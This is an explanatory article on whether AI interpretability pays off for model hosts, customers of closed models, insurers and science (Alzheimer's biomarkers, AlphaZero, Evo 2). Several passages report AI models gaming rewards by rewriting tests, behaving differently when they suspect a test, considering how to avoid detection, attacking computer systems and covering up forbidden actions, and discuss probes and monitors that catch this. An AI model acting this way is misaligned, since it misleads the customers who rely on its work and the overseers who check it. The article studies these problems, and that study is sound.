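Hosts worry mainly about malicious customers, but an honest customer's agent may also misbehave. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, usually as judged by an automatic check. An agent that satisfies the check without doing what the developer wanted is reward hacking. For example, a programming agent told to fix a fault in a payment system might instead rewrite the test that detects the fault. The customer would see every test pass, but the payment system would still be broken.

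Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), part of the research behind its probes, reports that three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked their rewards in 50% to 96% of runs on three common tests for agents. The hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions when the models were told to work them out. Copying is easy on public tests because the solutions may be in a model's training data. Models probably hack less often on a company's private code, where they have fewer remembered answers to copy.

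To find a signal of cheating inside the models, the researchers used short, artificial pieces of code. They averaged the activations for examples with reward hacking, did the same for examples without it, and subtracted:

d = mean(h, with hacking) − mean(h, without hacking)

The result is a direction in the activations, and a new passage scores highly if its activations point the same way. The researchers then searched internet text for the highest-scoring passages. One described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on a speed test rather than in normal use. Another described an image-conversion program that hid information in its output to use later. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to represent something general about gaming a measure.

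Goodfire reports that probes built on this work caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning. It also argues that reading everything would cost too much, citing a recent investigation in which Anthropic had 481 million transcripts to examine. At K3 prices, and counting each transcript as one exchange, probes would cost about $89,000, the cheap monitor $2.6 million and the premium monitor $96 million. All three figures are too low because transcripts are usually much longer than one exchange, but their ratios give a rough comparison.

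A customer with one programming agent has cheaper options than a probe. It can forbid the agent to change the tests, or keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them on the finished code. Both options rely on behavioural tests, so they also work on a closed model. A probe is more useful where nobody can write a good check, such as when an agent summarises 200 contracts and a lawyer has time to read only ten. The lawyer could start with the contracts for which the probe's score rose.

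### Tracing a fault to its source

A host can use a flag to spot a session where something may be wrong, but the flag doesn't remove the cause. If the model is at fault, the remedy may be in its training data. Goodfire has shown how to look for a remedy there, using Olmo 3, a recent model in the OLMo family. Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, described the work in September 2026.

Late in training, developers often show a model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the weights to make responses like the better one more likely. This preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this increased willingness to pairs in which the preferred response helped with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged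 it. Ai2 publishes every pair, along with versions of the model saved during training, so the researchers could alter the data, train again and measure whether the harmful behavior decreased while the improvements remained.

Their method can also predict, before a full training run, which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen. It found a change that developers would be unlikely to test for. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The same search could find harmful changes as well as harmless ones like this.

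Neither Baseten nor its customers could do this for Kimi K3 with the weights alone. A probe could show them that the model was too willing to help with a certain kind of request, but they would not have the training pairs that taught it to be. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the company has repeated the method on models as large as K3 and GLM, so size may be less of an obstacle than lack of access to the training data.

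Some deployers have useful data of their own. Suppose an insurer rents an open-weight model and trains it further on 20,000 pairs of replies that its staff have ranked. If the model then starts to promise refunds that the policy does not allow, the insurer can search for pairs in which a reply made the same promise, remove them and train again from the original weights. It would act as a developer for that part of the training and pay for the second run itself.

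## Customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT

If the insurer rents Claude or GPT instead of using an open-weight model, it can't read the model's activations or search its training data to find out why the assistant has started promising refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Many businesses that use language models are in this position. They can learn a lot from tests and records, but only the developer and those it gives access to can examine the model's internals.

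### What a customer can do from outside

The insurer's best tool is a set of test cases from its own work. It might collect 300 questions that policyholders have asked, run them through the model and have staff mark the answers. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n such questions without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's error rate is p, the chance that it answers n test questions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But an insurer that answers 100,000 questions a year would still give 1,000 wrong answers at a rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 correct answers in a row, which staff would take 500 hours to mark at a minute each. Testing is therefore much better at finding common faults than rare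 ones. If the rare faults are expensive, the insurer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do, for instance by letting it draft a refund but not send one.

Test questions can also differ from the inputs a model receives in use, which is a problem for developers too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. A customer can do something similar on a small scale by giving a new agent to a few employees, logging everything the agent does, and adding each failure to the test set.

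Customers in the same trade could also pool their test cases. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic said no single research team could explore every useful scenario alone. But an insurer may not want to show its rivals where its assistant fails.

Developers publish a system card with each major model. This long report describes how they tested the model and what faults they found. A customer can use it to decide what to test, but will learn much less about the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. For two of its models, OpenAI had said only that the data included public internet pages, material from partners, and information from users and its own trainers and researchers. The insurer could not tell from this whether a model had learned from old insurance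 disputes.

A contract can fill some gaps. The insurer might ask for notice before the developer changes or retires a version of the model, and for prompt warning of faults that other customers have reported. Advance notice may be more useful, because test results apply only to the version tested, as with the mammography software. A small customer will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, but it can still leave. The insurer's 300 questions work on any supplier's model, so it can test a rival in an afternoon. If the rival does better, the insurer can switch without finding out why, though it may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its other checks.

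### Why customers leave inspection to the developer

Even if Anthropic let customers pay for an inspection of Claude, few would have reason to. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million and would prevent a fault that costs 10,000 customers an average of $1,000 a year each. Together the customers would save $10 million in the first year, so the inspection would be worth doing. But a customer that paid for it alone would save only $1,000 that year, or $100,000 if it had a hundred times the average exposure. Once the developer repaired the model, every customer would get the new version, including competitors of the one that paid.

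If bᵢ is the benefit to customer i and k is the cost, customers as a group gain when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > k

but customer i will pay alone only when bᵢ > k. Economists call this free-riding, because each customer does best by waiting for another to pay. The insurer's own tests don't have this problem. They concern its own policies and its own customers, so most of the benefit stays with the insurer. A customer can therefore have good reason to spend money on tests and almost none to spend it on inspection, even when inspection would do more good overall.

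The developer can solve the problem by paying for the inspection itself and adding $500 to each customer's bill. It already has the weights and the training data, and only it can repair the model. But customers can't easily tell a thorough inspection from a superficial one, so a developer that spends $500,000 and describes the work well might attract as many of them as one that spends $5 million. Outside assessors could help if they were free to publish their findings and customers trusted them.

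### Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used interpretability before it released Claude Opus 4.6. One fault it investigated, which would have been obvious to any customer, was that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short English descriptions. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, based on slight and misleading cues.

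The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have been such a cue. The researchers changed it to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. This fitted the descriptions of the text before that word, which had already referred to Russian. They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the new language well before the model wrote in it.

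The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data for a cause, and they found faulty examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on these could reasonably learn to guess a user's native language and reply in it. The data are better evidence for this explanation than the descriptions, since anyone with access can read the examples.

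A customer could have detected the fault with a program that checks the language of each reply, and worked around it by rejecting replies in the wrong language and asking again. But the customer could not have found the faulty examples in Anthropic's data. Anthropic might have found them without reading any activations, by searching for prompts paired with responses in another language. The descriptions helped by suggesting where to look, which matters more when the fault is less obvious than a reply in Russian.

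### A model that suspects a test

The audit's other main finding concerned whether Claude suspects it is being tested, which is harder to see from outside. Anthropic tests its models in invented situations where they could do serious harm. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with compromising information it could use for blackmail. If Claude behaves well because it has guessed that the situation is a test, the result may not show how it would behave in a real one. Claude sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of its activations could show the same suspicion even when it hadn't written so. One described the situation as seemingly constructed to manipulate the model.

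The descriptions also showed signs of suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files. They did so on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming skill, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

These figures affect how much a customer can learn from a published test result. Suppose, to invent a result, that Claude did something destructive in 1% of runs. Let b be that rate and q the share of runs in which it suspected a test. If suspicion can only improve its behaviour, the rate without any suspicion would lie somewhere in the range

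b ≤ true rate ≤ b + q

With q at 16%, which is a rough measure, Claude's rate of misbehavior could be anywhere from 1% to 17%. It is 1% if Claude would have behaved well anyway in the runs where it was suspicious, and 17% if it would have misbehaved in all of them. A customer who knows only the 1% figure would not know how wide the range is.

Developers can narrow the range by suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later with Opus 4.6. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested, then ran automated audits and tests for deception, flattery and harmful actions by agents. They also tested its knowledge of biology to check whether the change had damaged its abilities. A separate section of the card covers model diffing, which compares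 the internals of two models to find what has changed.

Suppressing the suspicion gives more convincing evidence than describing it, because it produces behaviour that anyone can observe and count. The evidence isn't conclusive, since changing the activations may also alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to the test. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the experiment on one of its closed models without permission, so customers can only read the results and decide how much to trust them.

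Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, cheated on a training task, and according to Anthropic, the same method showed that it was considering how to avoid detection. For a business, such a finding is mainly a reason to check an agent's work separately. The business cannot infer from it whether the agent will cheat on the tasks the business gives it.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI took a closer interest in interpretability after its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how the AI had caused them, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with the startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's investors. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's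 research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that most neurons can be read without a sparse autoencoder.

Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. In November it agreed to a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

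Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it isn't necessarily bad for customers. If Goodfire finds a fault during training and OpenAI fixes it, every customer gets a better model. But a customer that wants independent evidence about GPT will get more from an assessor whose main job is to report to the public.

A team of six at Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Among other claims, it will check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt, which matters to any business that monitors an agent by reading its written reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or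 Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The results of both assessments could help a customer decide how much to rely on a system card.

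Critics say OpenAI promised more. In September, after details emerged of an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to staff is important because it shows assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

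The restrictions on scope may matter more to a customer than the restriction on messages. Apollo can examine the models and training records it has been given, but a fault could lie in a model or training run outside its assignment. A report that lists what the assessors could not examine would help customers avoid reading too much into a good result.

### Whether interpretability is good business

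Amodei argued in April 2025 that interpretability could also make money. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He expected demand from companies that avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its errors, and in some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation that an opaque model can't provide.

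The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because an American lender can test its reasons for refusing credit without knowing how the model works inside. The argument about limits on errors is better. A bank would pay well for proof that a model would never approve a payment over a certain size without permission, though ordinary software that blocks such payments whatever the model writes already gives nearly the same assurance. Interpretability would be worth more for errors that no simple rule can catch, such as bad advice that sounds reasonable.

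Amodei also said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). If the 2027 target means the end of that year, about a year remains, but published results fall far short of it. Neither *AuditBench* nor Anthropic's own auditing test suggests that the tools can detect most problems, though both used difficult planted faults and may understate how well researchers can find ordinary ones.

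Anthropic's plans have changed as well. In December 2026, Lindsey described nearer-term work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to investigate it afterwards. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people want to know what was happening inside the models when they acted. Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

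If anything, this change brings the team's work closer to the 2027 target, which was to detect problems and did not require a full explanation of the mechanism. But Lindsey's reasons concern safety, and he does not present the change as a response to customers who want explanations.

One AI safety researcher doubts that direct profit explains much of the money that companies put into mechanistic interpretability. The researcher guesses that commercial reasons account for less than half of the staff at AI companies who work on preventing AI from escaping human control. Another participant in the debate suggests that companies benefit indirectly, because the work trains people who can later become ordinary machine learning engineers. The first researcher is sceptical that companies fund it for that reason. Both argue partly from personal experience, and neither provides financial accounts or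 budgets.

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are some evidence that interpretability has commercial value, since a company would not consider spending more than $5 billion on something it believed had none. However, OpenAI is a developer and had security breaches to explain, and the price would also have covered Goodfire's staff and the chance to keep them from competitors. The talks show that interpretability can be valuable to a company that trains models, but they are little evidence of whether an insurer or a bank would pay more for a model because its developer had studied how it works inside.

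In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask why so little interpretability research has reached practice. They call a finding actionable if it helps people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. The discovery about language switching would qualify because it led Anthropic to faulty training data, whereas a diagram of how a model completes a rhyme would qualify only if somebody used it to improve something.

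They blame the problem partly on the research community's incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. Researchers also tend to compare their methods with one another instead of with simpler alternatives. When others made that comparison, they found that prompting and fine-tuning were often better ways to steer a language model's behaviour. Similarly, a small fine-tuned model matched the probe at Rakuten.

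The remaining obstacles are practical. Few people outside the field know how to use the tools. Customers of Claude or GPT can't use most of them even if they know how, because most of the tools need the model's weights, which these customers don't have.

Orgad and colleagues are more hopeful about what interpretability can do for developers. They expect it to allow small, precise repairs that would leave the rest of a model alone and be cheaper than retraining, though they accept that this is not yet fully practical. They also argue that nobody can be sure a model lacks deceptive abilities by testing it from outside. This is true however many tests are run, but searching the internals and finding no such abilities can't give certainty either while the tools miss most of what a model represents.

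In one of their examples, a system matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by sending questions to different models according to how uncertain the answers were. Reading uncertainty from activations would require access to the model, but a customer might get a similar benefit without it. The insurer could ask a cheap closed model each question three times and use an expensive one when the answers disagree.

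Some companies instead sell language models designed to be readable from the start, such as Guide Labs's Clarity. A buyer could run its own cases through both Clarity and the closed model it would otherwise rent, and compare the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readable model gave three more wrong answers in every hundred and each cost the insurer $20. Over 100,000 questions a year, the extra errors would cost $60,000. The readable model might still be the better purchase if the insurer's staff could use its explanations to spot and correct most of the errors before a policyholder saw them. The insurer would get no benefit from the extra expense if its staff had no time to read the explanations.

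### Who pays when a rented model is wrong

A policyholder who gets bad advice from an insurer's assistant will complain to the insurer, even if another company trained the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The passenger did not have to show how the chatbot had produced the mistake. The compensation was only about C$800, but the same fault could affect thousands of passengers.

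The business may then try to recover its loss from the developer. Contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the insurer pays $200,000 a year for a model and a fault costs it $3 million. With that cap, it could recover at most $200,000, about 7% of the loss, and only if it could show that the developer had broken the contract. That may be difficult if the developer never promised correct answers. A customer that spends $50 million a year has more power to negotiate a higher cap.

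The cap also weakens the developer's reason to inspect the model. If the fault costs 1,000 similar customers $3 million each, the total loss is $3 billion, but the developer's liability can't exceed $200 million. The developer might lose far more than that if the customers left. For most developers, the fear of losing business is probably a stronger reason to inspect a model than the fear of contract lawsuits.

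Insurance may not cover the rest. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms in January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business that expects its insurer to pay for a chatbot's mistakes therefore has reason to check its policy for such an exclusion. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to sell specialist policies, developed by a start-up called Armilla, against losses from faulty AI tools. These policies pay if a tool performs below initial expectations, which an insurer can judge from the tool's outputs.

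An insurer would lower its premiums in response to evidence from a model's internals if it believed that the evidence predicted claims. Suppose it expects $60,000 a year in claims from one business, and a good result from an audit of the model's internals would lower that estimate by 10%. It could cut the premium by $6,000 a year, which is far too little to persuade the business to pay for an audit. If 10,000 customers of the same model had similar policies, they would save $60 million a year in total. Here too the developer, rather than the customer, has reason to pay, because it could offer every customer a model that is cheaper to insure.

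Insurers have a further reason to care about faults inside a widely used model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If their errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will usually get between 80 and 120, so it can set a premium with some confidence. If they all rent the same model, and there is a 1% yearly chance of a fault that affects all of them at once, claims still average $100 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

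One customer's tests would reveal little about that risk, because the fault might appear only after an update or under an unusual instruction. An insurer with thousands of policies on one model could ask the developer for its audit or an assessor's report, and refuse cover or charge more without it. The insurer would have the money at stake and the bargaining power that individual customers lack. Insurers would need several years of records to learn whether models with good audits produce fewer claims, and therefore whether to accept evidence from activations.

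## Models that may know something scientists do not

A drug company often gets little from a correct answer alone, whereas an insurer can use one without knowing how a model reached it. If a model can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, the drug company still has to find out what a drug should act on. A diagnostics company can sell a test without knowing why it works, since hospitals accept Transpara because of a trial. But the company might prefer a simpler test that measures only what the diagnosis requires.

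Besides finding faults, these companies have reason to look inside a model to learn from it. If a model predicts better than experts who have the same data, it must be using the data differently. It may have found a pattern that nobody has noticed. But it may also weigh familiar evidence more consistently than people do, or rely on an accident in how the samples were collected, like the X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable". The model's accuracy doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but a researcher who can identify the pattern can test it in a laboratory.

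Laboratory tests are expensive, so a good list of candidates is worth money. If each test costs C and a share q of candidates turn out to be real, the laboratory spends C/q on average for each real one. If reading a model's internals raises that share from q₀ to q₁, then

saving per discovery = C/q₀ − C/q₁

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $50,000 and the share of tests that yield a discovery rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40. The cost per discovery then falls from $10 million to $2 million. In the calculation of what inspection is worth, the $8 million difference is part of s, the operating savings.

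### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA

Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases with AI, had a model that detected Alzheimer's from blood, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. The model might have been using any of thousands of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), and the company had limited laboratory time. Goodfire's researchers joined the company's team to find out which biomarkers mattered.

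The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for a letter of the sequence or for a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. Some of the DNA was cell-free, meaning fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The classifier combined the activations for many fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combined those summaries into one for each person.

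Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could recover a fragment's length and methylation from the activations, but were worse at recovering where in the genome it came from. To find out which of these the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how strongly each of its features influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

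Fragment length has a biological meaning. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, and the enzymes that break up a dying cell's DNA tend to cut between them. A piece wound around one spool is about 147 letters long, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next. When the researchers plotted the activations by fragment length, they got a smooth U-shaped curve whose bend stood out near these lengths. (Goodfire calls the curvature at 167 a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the shape is weak evidence.)

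The researchers then built a classifier that does not use Pleiades. They took seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They replaced the measurements with their ranks within each person, so that a blood sample with unusually short fragments everywhere would not look different for that reason alone. They kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the 81 people. They then fitted a logistic regression to those 11 ranks, producing a model that a doctor could read as easily as a credit scorecard.

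### Twenty-five new people

With 2,478 candidate measures and only 81 people, some measures will separate patients from healthy people by chance. Even if every measure were useless, about 124 would pass a standard 5% significance test. Resampling only partly protects against this, because it reuses the same 81 people. The classifier therefore needed to be tested on other people. Goodfire used 25 from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed from the first 81 in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

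| Measures used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so fragment length probably carries some information about the disease. The test can't establish that fragment length is better than methylation, because the intervals overlap widely. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08. Goodfire also tried two other combinations on the same people, and the best of six results on such a small group is likely to overstate the true accuracy.

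The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with and without Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to brain diseases.

The researchers warn that fragment length might reflect differences in sample collection rather than the disease. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on DNA fragments, reports that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change the measured lengths. The proportion of short fragments also rises within half an hour of eating. If a clinic drew patients' blood after breakfast and healthy volunteers' before it, a classifier could learn to detect who had eaten rather than who had the disease. Ranking the regions removes a change that affects them all equally, but slow processing also adds DNA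 from white blood cells, which could affect some regions more than others.

### Whether anyone needed to open the model

Researchers had already seen differences in fragment length without using Pleiades. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but less of it in fragments about 166 and 500 letters long, the lengths that correspond to one and three nucleosomes. Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's, a narrower claim than the "novel class" of biomarkers in its title. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* describes a much larger direct analysis, using cell-free DNA sequenced from 1,446 people, and reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645.

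*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) found no clear difference in fragment length between 35 patients and 35 healthy people. The medians were 167 and 165 letters, respectively, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This does not contradict Goodfire's result, since a median over the whole genome can hide changes in particular regions. But it suggests that anyone who checked only the overall length might have given up.

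Goodfire's comparison also shows how a laboratory could have found the pattern without the model. The researchers ran the same selection procedure on ordinary blood measurements of fragment length, methylation and cell types. Anybody with the 81 samples could have done this if they had thought to include fragment length, which cancer researchers had used for years. Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try fragment length first, which saved some time. Such a hint would be more valuable if there were many possible signals and each took months to test.

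Someone who already suspected that Pleiades relied on fragment length could also have tested this without looking inside the model, by trimming every fragment to the same length and checking whether the diagnoses got worse. Reading the activations is most useful when nobody has a hypothesis to test.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess is a cleaner test of whether people can learn from a model's internals, because programs play far better than people and a good move is easier to check than a theory of disease. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from its activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

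AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They looked for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

so that v stood for something the better plan had more of. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Many of these directions were useless or already familiar to chess players. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one on positions illustrating a given idea, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept an idea only if the training helped on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped those that they could describe as well with activations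 from human games as with activations from AlphaZero's own.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
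| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The fourth player's gain is printed as six percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better.) Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. They were very strong players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen to its advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material,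 but missed it in a later puzzle on the same idea.

The players improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But the results vary so much between ideas that treating the 13 ideas as the sample gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

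The study also had no comparison group for the grandmasters. The researchers accept that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They checked for a similar effect when teaching the early version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it less, but they did not do the same with the grandmasters. Without that check, we can't tell how much of the players' improvement came from the extracted ideas rather than from spending an hour with AlphaZero's best games. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals only to choose the examples, and the players never saw an activation or a description of an idea.

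### The tree of life inside Evo 2

Goodfire has also looked for knowledge in the DNA model described in Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. Researchers at Arc, Nvidia and several universities developed the model with Goodfire's help and trained it on genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* reports that the model's activations for different species lie along a curved surface, and that distances along this surface correspond to how closely the species are related.

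Biologists already had the tree of life, so they could check the method's result against it. Critics doubt that the match shows the method works. Species that separated recently tend to have similar DNA, and a model that gives similar activations to similar DNA will place them close together. Suppose a program only copied ten letters of each species' DNA. If two species differed in one letter and a third differed from both in five, anyone could work out the family tree from the copies, though the program had computed nothing about evolution.

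Goodfire tried to separate how closely species are related from how similar their DNA sequences are. The critics reply that its method leaves in other clues that related species tend to share, such as the proportion of each DNA letter in the whole genome. To show that Evo 2 uses the evolutionary tree, researchers would have to change a species' position on the surface and see whether the model's predictions about its DNA change accordingly.

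### From a pattern to an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether a network that predicts something can help people understand it. According to Claus Beisbart in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), a person who understands why something happened has an explanation that is at least roughly correct, has good reason to accept it, and can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. He also requires the explanation to contain something more than a successful prediction, such as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism.

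Beisbart writes out a network's prediction as an argument: the input data are true, the world behaves according to the network's function f, and therefore the output is true. If a weather network has an excellent record, that is a good reason to believe the second premise. But a scientist who knows only how to train and run the network can't tell whether f contains the laws of fluid motion or nothing that a physicist would call an explanation. So she can justifiably predict a storm without understanding why it will come.

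Some researchers seem to have found a law inside a network. One team trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the team had built two of Newton's other laws into the network and arranged it so that its connections stood for forces. Goodfire did not recover a comparable theory of Alzheimer's from Pleiades, which had none built in.

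By Beisbart's standard, the 11-measure classifier improves on Pleiades but does not yet provide an explanation. A scientist can state what it relies on and work out how its prediction would change with a different measurement. She doesn't know whether or how the disease shortens the fragments, and would need laboratory experiments to find out. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model was just as readable, and anyone who took it to show cause and effect would have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

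Beisbart accepts that networks are useful for discovery, and that scientists who investigate thoroughly can use them to gather information relevant to an explanation. Goodfire makes this kind of claim when it describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", which means deciding what to test first.

### What the finding has earned

Goodfire lists testable hypotheses among the results of its work for Prima Mente, but reports no revenue or savings. It says laboratory validation is under way and a publication will follow. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published the results, and the larger studies of fragment patterns do not test Goodfire's 11 measures.

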